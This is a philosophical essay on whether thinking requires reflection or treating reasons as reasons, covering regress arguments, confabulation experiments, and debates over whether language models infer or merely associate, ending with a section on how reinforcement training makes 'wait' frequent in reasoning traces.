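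One can question whether the considering has to be an act. In 2001, the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson used Carl Ginet's example of someone who leaves a room by turning the doorknob and pushing. She uses her knowledge that this opens the door without stopping to put it into words. Stanley and Williamson argued that skill might therefore consist of knowing facts, which Ryle denied. If they are right, the regress doesn't refute that theory. But this doesn't help someone who thinks that every thought needs prior reflection, since the woman at the door uses her knowledge without reflecting on it.

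### Carroll's tortoise

An older regress concerns inference. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a comic dialogue from 1895, Achilles has just caught up with the Tortoise, who asks him to look at a piece of reasoning from Euclid:

- (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to a third line.
- (Z) Those two sides are therefore equal to each other.

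The Tortoise accepts A and B but says he does not yet accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. He challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant C, and the Tortoise does so once Achilles has written it down. The argument now has three premises, and the Tortoise sees no need to accept Z until he has also granted D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The same reasoning then requires E, and so on. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise says they have reached 1,001 steps and have several million to go.

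Carroll drew no moral, but philosophers usually take the dialogue to show that a rule for drawing conclusions cannot function as just another premise. However many premises a person accepts, she still has to move from them to the conclusion. If she first had to accept a statement permitting that move, she would need permission to apply that statement too. So she must make some inferences without first considering whether they are allowed. Similarly, a computer program can contain instructions for following instructions, but the processor has to carry out some of them without looking up how.

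The dialogue rules out only the idea that regarding the premises as support for the conclusion is itself a further premise. It does not show that people can infer without regarding their premises this way. The "taking condition", which requires them to do so, needs separate treatment.

### Deliberation as something people do for reasons

In 2012, the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder applied the regress to deliberation. They began by observing that deliberating is a voluntary activity and that people do voluntary activities for reasons.

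Suppose a man sits down to decide whether to sell his car. He has a reason to deliberate now, because the insurance runs out the next day. If people could act for a reason only after deliberating about whether to act, he would first have had to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end. The same problem comes up within his deliberation. When he turns from the cost of the insurance to the trouble of getting to work by train, he takes a sensible step without deliberating about whether to take it.

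Arpaly and Schroeder concluded that people must be able to think and act for reasons through processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary. The thought of the train comes to the man at the right moment because it bears on his decision. They added that once we admit such processes, we should expect to find them everywhere. On this view, deliberation is a valuable tool for hard problems, and people use it by means of the same unreflective abilities that it helps.

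A critic could say that much deliberation is involuntary, since reasons for and against something often occur to people whether they want them to or not, as may happen to a woman who lies awake worrying about a job offer. But the critic would then agree that an involuntary process can produce relevant thoughts, which is what Arpaly and Schroeder wanted to show. Their argument would face a greater threat if people always began to deliberate for no reason, but the man with the expiring insurance plainly has one.

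### Korsgaard's reflective endorsement

A defender of reflection could stop the regress by saying that something counts as thought only if it is an act of reflection or follows from one. Reflection itself would then need no prior reflection. Such an exception can make sense. Appeals end at a supreme court, for example, and its verdicts are still valid. But the law gives a supreme court its position, so we should ask what would give reflection a similar one.

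The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gave an influential account of why reflection might matter this much in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), although she was explaining the authority of reasons, not defining thought. A dog that feels like biting will bite unless fear or training stops it. A woman who feels an urge to send an angry reply to a colleague's rude email can step back and ask whether the urge gives her a reason to send it. Korsgaard wrote, in a passage Declan Smithies quotes in *Reflection On*, that "the normative word 'reason' refers to a kind of reflective success". On this account, the woman has a reason to act on her urge if it withstands her scrutiny, and otherwise she has only an urge.

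This picture is attractive because it explains the difference between acting on a desire and merely being pushed by one, and why "I felt like it" is such a poor justification. Korsgaard did not say that scrutiny comes before every thought. She also allowed that perceptions and desires guide what animals do, though in her view animals do not step back and question them.

### Kornblith's objection

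Hilary Kornblith argued in *On Reflection* (2012) that philosophers have appealed to reflection to solve problems that also arise for reflection itself. Tweedt (2015) describes how Kornblith applied this argument in four areas, which the table summarises.

| Area | The problem reflection should solve | The same problem one level up |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A belief may be inaccurate | The belief that it is accurate may be inaccurate |
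| Reasons | One belief may not serve as a reason for another | A belief about what supports what may not rest on reasons either |
| Freedom | A desire may be alien to the person it moves | The desire to be moved by it may be alien too |
| Norms | A person may believe or want what she should not | She may judge this by standards she should not have |

The woman with the email decides that her anger is a good reason to reply because she thinks nobody should ever let an insult pass. If she ought not to hold that standard, her scrutiny has made matters worse. She could examine the standard too, but she would have to use other standards to do it.

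Korsgaard answered that a reasoner should keep reflecting until no further question remains. Smithies objects that this idealises only how long people reflect, not how well. A man with terrible standards could reflect for a year and be completely satisfied with the result. Korsgaard could require him to reflect well, but she would then be relying on standards of good reflection, when she wanted reflection to explain where standards come from. The objection seems right at least in that someone who stops asking questions does not thereby make the regress harmless.

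Some of Kornblith's critics object that he treats reflection as a way of observing one's own mind. When a hiker asks herself whether she should believe that a bridge is safe, she looks at the bridge, and in concluding that she should believe it, she normally comes to believe it. She doesn't need another act of reflection to find out what she believes. This stops one regress, but her conclusion could still be wrong.

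Kornblith's regress is less damaging than Ryle's. If Ryle is right, the legend implies that no one can do anything intelligently, whereas Kornblith's argument shows that reflection cannot by itself guarantee accuracy, freedom or good standards. But Kornblith's argument does make the supreme court comparison look doubtful, because a second-order belief is still a belief, and nothing about it exempts it from a demand we make on all other beliefs.

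Tweedt questions whether Kornblith can consistently argue this way, since his book is itself a reflection on the value of reflection. If it persuades readers to be more careful about their beliefs, then second-order thinking has improved them. Kornblith could answer that he never denied that reflection helps, only that it is special. He also relied largely on psychologists' experiments on other people. Reasoning from those experiments is reflection in Dewey's sense of careful thought about evidence, but it is not the examination of one's own mind that Kornblith criticised.

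### Requiring the ability instead of the act

The usual way to avoid the regress is to require only that a thinker be able to reflect. In 2015, Andrew McAninch defended the related requirement that a person acts for a reason only if she recognises something as a reason and this recognition moves her. Her recognition seems to need a reason too, and so a further act of recognition. The threat of a regress is much smaller if recognising a reason is partly a matter of how she is disposed to act, rather than a step she must take first.

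Requiring only an ability can still lead to a regress. Suppose a thought counts as a thought only if the thinker could reflect on it. A man who thinks that the milk has gone off must then be able to reflect on that thought. His reflection would also be a thought, so he must be able to reflect on that too, and so on. He doesn't have to do any of this, but he has to be able to do it at every level, and most people lose track after a few. Smithies makes the same point about justified belief. Human beings have a limited capacity for reflection, so requiring the capacity instead of the act does not remove the regress.

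The regress disappears if the requirement applies to the thinker and not to each thought. On this version, something thinks only if it can reflect on at least some of its thoughts. When the man reflects on the milk, his reflection counts as thought because he already has that ability, and he doesn't also need to be able to reflect on that reflection.

Arpaly and Schroeder's argument still challenges this version, since they also rejected the idea that merely possible deliberation is what makes people act for reasons. The possible deliberation would have to be for reasons too, so we still wouldn't know what acting for a reason consists in. A defender can say that reflection is a mark of thinkers and not what makes their thoughts thoughts. But then she needs to explain why a creature that does everything else a thinker does, but lacks this mark, would fail to think.

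Smithies gives reflection a different role, as a standard for judging beliefs. He discusses Laurence BonJour's example of Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. One day Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour held that this belief is unjustified because Norman should have reflected on it. But if justification required reflection, hardly any of people's beliefs would be justified, and the reflections would themselves need justifying.

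Being capable of reflection is not enough to justify Norman's belief, since he may have the capacity and not bother to use it. Children and animals also seem to have justified beliefs even if they cannot reflect. Smithies therefore proposes that a belief is justified if it *would* survive ideal reflection by someone with the same evidence, while still resting on the same basis. Nobody has to actually reflect on it. A child's belief that there is a dog in front of her would survive, but Norman's belief would not.

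Smithies admits that his account is partly circular, because ideal reflection means reflection that is itself justified. That circularity may be acceptable in a theory of justification, but the account is little help to someone who wants to make reflection a condition of thinking, because its standard applies to a belief the child already has.

### Shoppers who misjudge their reasons

Kornblith also argued that people are bad at reflecting, and much of his evidence concerns people's mistakes about why they believe or choose things. The most famous experiments come from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their own higher mental processes.

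Researchers ran two studies in shops, which they presented to passers-by as consumer surveys. In one, 378 people compared four different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of stockings. The researchers asked which item was of the best quality and why. If position made no difference, each pair of stockings should have received about 13 votes. From left to right, the pairs received roughly 6, 9, 16 and 21, so the rightmost pair got about three and a half times as many votes as the leftmost. When the researchers asked directly whether position had influenced them, virtually everyone said it had not, according to a summary from MIT OpenCourseWare.

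Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false explanation without realising it. For example, in a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces in photographs, then sometimes used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. Many of those who didn't notice explained why they had preferred the face in their hand.

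There are several reasons to interpret the stocking study cautiously. Researchers have not always found a preference for the rightmost of several identical items. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested in 1978 that the order in which people examined the stockings may have mattered more than their position. Shoppers would remember the last pair best, so it might have seemed a little smoother or better made to them. In that case, "it felt smoother" could be an honest report of what moved them, even though the stockings were identical. The question was also strange because it implied that one of four identical pairs was the best.

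*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misunderstood what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may be able to introspect her process of deciding, but the position of the stockings is a cause of that process, and there is no reason to expect introspection to reveal it. The article adds that sceptics confuse introspection with working out an explanation afterwards. These are fair points about introspection in general, but they don't justify the shoppers' own explanations, because the shoppers confidently denied an influence they couldn't rule out.

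The example of the shoppers does not by itself show that reflection is unreliable. Smithies points out that a shopper who reflected carefully could have discovered that she had no good reason to prefer the pair on the right, even if she never learned why she had chosen it. He also cites a 1962 experiment in which people did better at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, when they had to give a reason for each move.

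In *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, Ambardekar (2024) makes a similar point with two detectives who both believe that the butler committed a murder. One believes it because of racial prejudice. He asks himself what his reasons are, makes up some respectable ones, and is reassured. The other has no idea where his belief came from either, but he goes through the evidence again and finds that the butler's employer planted it. He corrects his mistake without finding out why he made it. The example shows that reflection can succeed without accurate knowledge of one's motives, but not how often people reflect like the second detective.

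Kornblith thought they seldom do, because people tend to look for evidence that agrees with them. Ambardekar accepts this for the sake of argument, but replies that it concerns people who reflect alone. People are much better at finding faults in one another's arguments than in their own. In one experiment, researchers showed participants their own earlier arguments as if they were somebody else's, and more than half of those who didn't notice rejected the arguments.

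Groups also do better on problems with a definite answer. For example, if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is 5. According to figures Ambardekar cites, 83% of people working alone get at least one of three such questions wrong, while people in groups of three or more get all three right. It seems unlikely that groups in general would score perfectly, and in many cases one member may have seen the answer and convinced the others. Disagreement can also make people more stubborn, especially about politics or religion. Ambardekar claims only that Kornblith's evidence does not show social reflection to be unreliable, not that it is reliable overall.

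Social reflection does not stop the regress, though. If a juror's opinion counted as thought only after another juror had examined it, the second juror's criticism would need examining by a third, and so on. In a jury of twelve, the task would eventually have to return to a juror who had already taken part.

Whether reflection is reliable is a different question from whether thinking requires it. Human memory is unreliable, but nobody could follow a long argument without it. A creature could also be excellent at reflecting but still do most of its thinking without reflection. The stockings experiment does count against a much stronger criterion, that people think only if they correctly identify their reasons. The shoppers got their reasons wrong, but they had surely been thinking when they felt the fabric and compared the pairs.

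### Infants and animals

The regress rules out the claim that every thought needs a prior act of reflection. Requiring the reflection to occur at the same time as the thought does not help, since the thinker would then need infinitely many reflections at once. The claim that every thought must be one the thinker could reflect on also fails for finite minds, unless "could" is read very loosely. The regress does not rule out the claim that a thinker must have a general ability to reflect, but that is not evidence for the claim, and infants and animals are a good test of it.

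Kornblith discussed several creatures that seem to think without being able to reflect. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lead a predator away from its nest. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks. Three-year-old children talk sensibly, although many of them fail the false belief task. In a typical version, a child watches a boy put chocolate in a cupboard and leave, and then sees his mother move it to a drawer. When asked where the boy will look for it, most three-year-olds say the drawer. If they don't yet understand that a belief can be false, they presumably can't ask whether one of their own is false. Some psychologists think the task is hard for other reasons, so three-year-olds may understand more about belief than their answers suggest.

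If thinking requires a present ability to reflect, a child who fails to reflect in this sense does not think, even while explaining why she wants the red cup. Some monkeys might qualify because of their performance on memory tests, but the plover probably would not. A defender could count children as thinkers because they will be able to reflect later. Then a baby who looks for a toy under a blanket is thinking, but a puppy who does the same is not, because of what will happen years later. Both results are reasons to doubt that thinking requires the ability to reflect, though neither is a contradiction.

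Smithies better explains what the ability is needed for. When a dog digs up a flower bed, we blame its owner, because the dog cannot understand the demand to respect other people's flowers. Smithies argues that holding someone responsible makes sense only if they can understand such demands and use that understanding to regulate what they believe and do. On his account, infants and animals can have justified beliefs and even know things, but nobody can reasonably hold them responsible for what they believe.

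This changes what a critic of machine thought can show with the surviving claim. If a chess program cannot reflect, that may be a good reason not to blame it for a bad move, but it does not settle whether the program was thinking about the move. The critic also cannot object simply that a machine's reflections, if it has any, consist of steps it does not reflect on, because the same is true of the reflections of the juror, the chef and the man with the car.

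## Must a thinker take its reasons to be reasons?

A woman hears "salt" on the radio, and the word "pepper" comes into her mind. Then she notices that the ground outside her front door is wet and concludes that it rained in the night. In both cases one thing leads her to think of another, but she accepts the wet ground as support for her belief about the rain, whereas "salt" merely triggers "pepper". This difference affects how she responds to new information. If a neighbour tells her that a street-cleaning lorry has just gone past, she will no longer be sure that it rained. But "salt" will go on reminding her of "pepper" even if he tells her that salt is a mineral and pepper is a fruit.

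On the reasons reading, to reflect is to do what she does with the wet ground. Reacting to something that happens to be a good reason is not enough. In *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, Silverstein imagines being so terrified of fire that he bolts when an alarm goes off. The alarm is a good reason to leave and it makes him leave, but in his panic he does not register that it counts in favour of leaving. A calmer colleague who leaves because the alarm probably means danger responds to it as a reason. People can also treat bad reasons as reasons, as a gambler does when he bets on red because black has come up five times.

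Philosophers disagree about how much thought this takes.

### Davidson and the concept of belief

Donald Davidson gave one of the most demanding answers in *Rational Animals* (1982), where he argued that nothing can have beliefs unless it has the concept of a belief. His example is someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, and finds no coin. The argument runs roughly like this:

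1. Anything that has beliefs can be surprised.
2. To be surprised is to be aware of a difference between what one believed and what one now believes.
3. This awareness is a belief about a belief, so it requires the concept of a belief.
4. So anything that has beliefs has the concept of a belief.

Davidson added that this concept involves understanding that beliefs can be true or false, which he thought a creature could learn only by communicating in language. He also held that all thought depends on belief, so he concluded that dogs and babies do not think.

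Yet animals and babies do seem surprised. In 1928 the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh let monkeys watch him put a piece of banana under a cup, then swapped it for lettuce when they couldn't see. A monkey that lifted the cup would leave the lettuce, look around, and sometimes shriek at the people watching. In 1992 Karen Wynn reported that five-month-old babies who had seen two dolls go behind a screen looked longer if the screen dropped to show only one.

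Davidson could say that these reactions are not surprise in his sense, because the monkey is concerned with the missing banana, not its own mistake. But most adults who find their pocket empty also just wonder where the coin is. If surprise requires more than that, it is no longer clear why every believer must be capable of it, since a monkey could correct its beliefs about cups and bananas without having any beliefs about beliefs.

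Davidson also pointed out how hard it is to say exactly what an animal believes. A dog barks at an oak, apparently because it thinks a cat has climbed the tree. The oak may be the oldest tree in sight, but it would be odd to say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oldest tree. This shows that our words describe the dog's state of mind badly, but it doesn't show that the dog has no beliefs.

Davidson thought that understanding depends on dealing with other speakers and with objects in a shared world. He would therefore have asked whether language models understand the word "believe", even though they can use it correctly and so might seem to do better than dogs here.

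### Boghossian's taking condition

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, considers someone who wakes up, recalls that it rained in the night, and concludes that the streets are wet. Under Boghossian's taking condition, he infers this only if he takes his premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) note in *How LLMs Might Think* that Boghossian denies this requires a second-order state. His denial makes sense, because the thought that rain means wet streets is about rain and streets, not about the thinker's own mind.

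Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, uses the example of a depressive to show what a thinker adds by taking its reasons to be reasons. Whenever this man thinks that he is having fun, he goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought triggers the second, but he doesn't base one belief on the other, and nobody could criticise him for doing so. When someone infers, the premises become their reason for the conclusion, so other people can judge that reason good or bad and hold the person responsible for how well they reason.

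When people conclude that the streets are wet, they usually don't notice themselves taking their premises to support that conclusion. Boghossian replies that they do this tacitly, much as a long-term plan can guide someone who is not thinking about it. To avoid the regress in Carroll's dialogue, he also has to explain how taking can work without being an extra premise. He compares it to a tennis player's intention to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left, which controls the stroke without further inference.

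Some philosophers reject the condition. Wright (2012) accepts that anyone who keeps it cannot avoid the regress by supposing that the steps happen below the level of the person, and concludes that philosophers should drop the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it cannot explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference.

A logic gate plainly fails the condition. Boghossian excludes all computers, because people hold a machine's designers or users responsible for its conclusions, not the machine. He also doubts that animals qualify. A piping plover learns that a particular intruder is harmless and stops pretending to have a broken wing when it appears. Kornblith called this reasoning and contrasted the plover with a frog that keeps snapping up lead shot as if it were a fly. Boghossian thinks the plover lacks the control needed to have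 done otherwise. Yet he includes young children, such as a boy playing hide and seek who sees a girl's bicycle against a tree and concludes that she must be behind a different tree. It is not obvious that a small child controls his conclusions much better than a plover does.

Boghossian says he chose the notion of inference that matters for judging how rational people are, so a machine that doesn't infer in this sense may still think in some other way. The fact that people don't hold machines responsible is also weak evidence about what happens inside machines, since the practice might change if people came to believe that machines reason.

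### Rules built into the system

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) want an account that covers quick and unconscious inference. In one example, you are too absorbed in Descartes to consciously register your apartment door, but a moment later you believe that your roommate is home. Your nosy landlord is at the door more often, so an association should have made you think of him. But you know he is abroad, and you seem to have used that fact without noticing.

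They call the basic kind of inference a bare inferential transition. A step from one mental state to another counts as one if both states have a sentence-like structure, a rule built into the system leads from one structure to the other, and nothing else intervenes. For example, someone who thinks that Bertha is a brown cow will normally go on to think that Bertha is a cow. The same rule would take her from "this is a red bus" to "this is a bus", because the rule depends on the thought's structure and not on its subject. The thinker doesn't have to represent the rule.

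They cite an experiment in which people saw a statement of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds, and then p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice it. Seeing p primed them for q. Seeing q instead did not prime them for p, even though they had just read both. An association between p and q would normally work in both directions.

An AND gate behaves as a logical rule requires, but its inputs are voltages with no internal structure, so it makes no bare inferential transitions. A system wired to go from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" makes none either, because its built-in rule is about rain and streets, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do not count such a rule as logical. But a short program that stores sentences and applies "if p, and if p then q, then q" would seem to qualify, provided that its sentences count as mental representations. For such programs, the argument from simple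 devices becomes an argument about what makes a stored sentence a thought.

Animals qualify if their thoughts have the right structure, which is hard to establish from behaviour. In a story attributed to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, a hunting dog comes to a place where the trail could continue in three directions. It sniffs at two of them and runs off in the third without sniffing. It may have ruled out the first two, or the third may simply have attracted it most. The same uncertainty applies to language models. Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that such networks have limited ability to recombine parts systematically. This evidence counts against sentence-like representations, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

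### Buckner's lions

In 2019 Cameron Buckner proposed an account of inference that does not require anything like sentences in the head. As Gottlieb and colleagues describe it, the simplest inferences are judgements that the present case is similar to earlier ones. Lions rarely hunt giraffes, which can kick them, but lions in one African reserve have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness there has to interpret an ambiguous sight, because the same giraffe would be dangerous on firm ground. Buckner regards her judgement as a refined form of association and sees no sharp boundary between association and inference.

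A logic gate fails this standard because it doesn't learn or compare anything. A language model might well pass, because training makes it respond to new text based on that text's similarity to earlier text, and it can treat the same word differently in different contexts. A spam filter might pass too, since it learns from old messages how to classify new ones. Buckner could require more flexibility than a spam filter has, but he would then have to say how much.

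### Stoljar and Zhang's argument

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue from a claim about rationality. In outline:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The argument is valid, because nothing can be both rational and not rational. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends with.

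Premise 1 allows for the ordinary mistakes that psychologists find in people. Stoljar and Zhang support it by imagining someone whose beliefs never respond correctly to his evidence. They think it would be better to suppose that he isn't a thinker than to suppose that he is such an irrational one. This resembles Davidson's view that we can interpret someone as having beliefs only if we find him largely rational.

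Premise 2 depends on what ChatGPT's evidence is. Stoljar and Zhang think this evidence consists of facts about statistical patterns among words. If ChatGPT infers that Paris is in France from the fact that "Paris" often appears near "France", it has confused words with the things they stand for. If its conclusion is also only about words, the inference may be correct, but it gives little support to the view that ChatGPT thinks about the world.

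This premise seems doubtful, because patterns among words can be evidence about cities. A historian who had only old letters could learn where Paris is from how the writers used the name, since people who write about a place usually know something about it. But the historian also knows that people wrote the letters, and a defender of the premise can ask whether ChatGPT has any such background belief.

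### Bad inferences are still inferences

Gottlieb and colleagues attack premise 1. Anyone who is irrational in Stoljar and Zhang's sense makes incorrect inferences. An incorrect inference is still an inference, as a teacher assumes when marking a pupil's inference wrong. Inferring is a kind of thinking, so anyone who is irrational in this sense thinks.

On all three accounts of inference, an inference can be bad and still be an inference. A person can take weak evidence to support a conclusion, and a mind could have a bad rule built into it. The lioness may misjudge the depth of the sand, but she has still made a judgement.

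This is right about single inferences, but it does not fully answer the case of the person who gets everything wrong. Suppose a man says, "It's Tuesday, so the soup is taller than France", and everything else he says is like this. At some point his listeners would stop taking his "so" as a sign of inference. They could agree that bad inferences are inferences and still doubt that he was making any. Premise 1 is defensible if it means only that complete failure is evidence against thought. But the premise is then hard to use against ChatGPT, which gives many sensible answers, unless its evidence really is only about words.

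Gottlieb and colleagues also distinguish two ways of not being rational. An irrational thinker infers badly, whereas a stone is arational because it makes no inferences. They suggest that a thinker could be arational too, if its thoughts followed one another only by association. When the word "unscrupulous" makes someone think of lawyers, people call that thinking. If they are right, thinking does not require treating anything as a reason, and the woman at the door was thinking when "pepper" came into her mind.

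### Four ways to change a language model

Gottlieb and colleagues hold that language models, if they think at all, probably think only by association. Their test is what can change a step from one thought to another. If you learned that your bananas had only looked yellow because of a prank, you would stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. But a man who got sick from eating poisoned fish may feel ill at the smell of that fish for years, even though he knows the poison was to blame.

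Associations change through extinction or counterconditioning. In extinction, a dog that expects food when a bell rings hears the bell repeatedly without getting food, until it stops salivating. In counterconditioning, something acquires the opposite value, as when shocks from a collar teach a dog not to leave the yard. If only these methods, and not giving reasons, can directly change a step of thought, the step is probably associative. The table shows how Gottlieb and colleagues classify the ways of changing a model.

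| Method | Example | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training | A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" reads Wikipedia and stops following "sleep" with "furiously" | Extinction |
| Fine-tuning | Human raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question", and the model stops writing it | Counterconditioning |
| Changing settings | A higher "temperature", which makes unlikely words more likely, varies the answers to "Where is Paris?" | Not a direct change to any particular step |
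| Chatting | A user tells the model that Baltimore is not in Texas | Not rational persuasion |

They compare changing the settings to fitting someone with electrodes that make him think of food whenever he does maths. The electrodes could disrupt both inferences and associations, so disrupting them wouldn't show which he had been making.

The account of training is plausible, but it can't settle the matter alone. A pupil who loses marks every time she divides by zero will eventually stop, but this wouldn't show that all her algebra was association. The test requires that giving reasons does not work, so the argument depends on whether giving reasons works in a chat.

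### Is chatting rational persuasion?

A user can give a model the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, and ask what goes with 4. A model that answers 9 seems to have found the rule y = 2x + 1. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this does not look much like associative learning, but they deny that chatting is rational persuasion. Their main argument goes like this:

1. To persuade someone rationally is to give her a reason that becomes her own reason for changing her mind.
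2. A consideration becomes her own reason only if she believes it.
3. If a language model has beliefs, its weights store them. (The weights are the numerical settings that training adjusts.)
4. Chatting does not change the weights.
5. So nothing a user types can become the model's own reason.

The phrase "her own reason" matters because a good reason for an action may play no part in why someone does it. Vegetables are healthy, but that is not why a boy eats them if he does so only to please his parents.

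Premise 3 is the weakest. A model's activations change with every message, even though its weights do not. Gottlieb and colleagues count momentary judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs, and a momentary judgement might exist only in the activations. Henry Molaison, an American patient, could form hardly any lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953 but could still hold a conversation. If someone in his condition said that it had rained last night, then heard about the street-cleaning lorry and took it back, he would have changed his mind for a reason, even if he forgot the whole exchange within ten minutes. Gottlieb and colleagues could point out that the model will give its old answer in the next chat, but the patient might also give his old answer the next time he was asked.

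Chatting also seems to pass the banana test. If a user writes that bananas are blue in a certain story, a model can answer at once that a banana in the story is blue, whereas extinguishing a conditioned association would take many repetitions.

Gottlieb and colleagues also consider the less demanding proposal that chatting persuades a model by directing its attention to what matters. They reply with the philosopher Susanna Siegel's view that attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it. For example, an employer might dwell on certain parts of a CV because of something he inferred from a prejudice. So we would have to know whether a model makes inferences before we could say whether its attention is of this kind.

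If that is correct, attention cannot show whether chatting is rational persuasion, but the argument depends on its not being so. Gottlieb and colleagues say that chatting at best leaves the evidence about a model's mind unchanged. That would be a good reason to suspend judgement, but they conclude that such a mind is probably purely associative.

### Reasoning models

Gottlieb and colleagues do not discuss reasoning models, but their argument easily extends to such models. A model's weights stay the same while it writes a reasoning trace, so by their argument nothing in the trace could become a belief or the model's reason for its answer. They would presumably also describe rewarding a model for correct final answers as counterconditioning.

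But a trace can show a model correcting itself, which a single reply to a user usually does not. A model might write that the ground is wet, suggest rain, bring up the lorry, and withdraw the suggestion without anyone correcting it. If the later steps depend on the earlier ones, which experiments on reasoning traces have to establish, then the model revises its conclusion because of a consideration it raised itself. The written steps then serve some of the functions that beliefs serve when a person solves a problem, which makes premise 3 even harder to accept. Association might still explain the sequence, however, with each step calling up the next as one line of a song brings back the following line.

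The word "therefore" in a trace doesn't show that the model takes one thing to support another, because the word also appears in logic textbooks, and a textbook doesn't take anything to support anything else. A better test would keep the form of an argument and change its subject, to see whether the model draws the conclusion as reliably from nonsense as from ordinary statements about rain. People did something like this in a study that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite. Participants judged whether conclusions followed from their premises, and their judgments of valid arguments were hardly affected by conclusions as absurd as "a feather is heavy". A model that did equally well would meet part of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard, but the test would not show whether the model has sentence-like internal states.

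### The case for minds in language models

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations instead of a theory of inference. One such observation is that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. They then rely on connections between mental states. Roughly, whoever answers a question knows something, whoever knows something believes it, and whoever acts has intentions.

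Anyone who takes the observation literally will find it hard to deny that ChatGPT has beliefs. Searle would presumably reject the literal reading, since people also say that a thermostat knows when the room is cold. Cappelen and Dever reply that talk of ChatGPT's understanding is not metaphor, loose talk or pretence. Even if they are right, the observation is weak evidence that ChatGPT makes inferences, because an association between "France" and "Paris" could produce the same answer.

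They also describe what they call the "just an X" fallacy, which some critics commit when they conclude that a language model is just a text predictor because it predicts text. By the same reasoning, Michael Jordan was just a basketball player because he was a basketball player. Gottlieb and colleagues avoid this mistake because they argue for the word "only" and count associative thinking as real thinking.

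Cappelen and Dever also object to treating poor performance as evidence that there is no mind. Small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody doubts that they think. This objection works against critics who collect a chatbot's mistakes, but it works less well against Stoljar and Zhang, because the person they imagine never gets anything right.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, apply the "just" argument to people. If a simple training goal could produce only a simple system, then evolution would have made humans "just next-child producers". Hussain and colleagues take no position on whether language models have cognition, but their comparison shows that the training goal does not settle the question.

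Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, add that predicting the next word can be a reasoning task, as when the text reads "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Training on such examples might teach a model to reason or only to use a shortcut. They also discuss mistakes that look associative. Many people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark say two, forgetting that it was Noah. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a surgeon turns out to be the injured boy's mother. They gave the same answer to a version in which the mother was already dead. Such mistakes are evidence that people use association, but not that they never reason in any other way, and Grzankowski and colleagues say the same about models.

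They think that people can reasonably ascribe beliefs and desires to language models, on accounts of those states that require little more than internal states with the right content and effects. But they suggest that rational deliberation, like consciousness, may require a much more integrated mind, and advise more caution about ascribing it. On this view, a model could believe that the ground is wet and that it rained, but it could still be doubtful whether the model had ever treated the wet ground as a reason to believe that it rained.

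## Do language models reflect when they write out their reasoning?

A reasoning model might write, "The ground is wet, so it rained. Wait, a street-cleaning lorry has just gone past, so maybe it didn't." If a person said this, we would say that she had reconsidered. For a model, we need to answer three separate questions. The first is whether the written reasoning contains any checking or revision, or only words that sound like it. The second is whether the revision improves the answer. The third is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning at all, since a model might produce the reasoning without using it, just as a pupil who already knows the answer may write out the working only to please the teacher.

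### How "wait" becomes frequent

A reasoning model writes its trace one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, as it writes anything else. It then produces a special token that ends the trace and writes its answer. People often write "wait" just before they correct themselves, so a model trained on their text is more likely to write a correction after that word.

Developers then train the model on problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts and writes "wait" in 40 of them. It gets 24 of those 40 right (60%) and 30 of the other 60 right (50%). A common method gives each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the average, which here is 0.54. Attempts with "wait" score 0.06 on average and the others score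 -0.04, so training makes the word more frequent.

The program checks only the final answer, so what the model wrote after "wait" does not directly affect the reward. In a successful attempt, the word may have introduced a correction that led to the right answer. It may also have appeared for another reason, for example because successful attempts were longer and left more room for calculation. Some smaller models never receive this training and only learn to imitate a larger model's traces, so they could pick up "wait" as a matter of style. We have to look at what follows the word to find out whether a model has reconsidered anything.

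### Checking without "wait"

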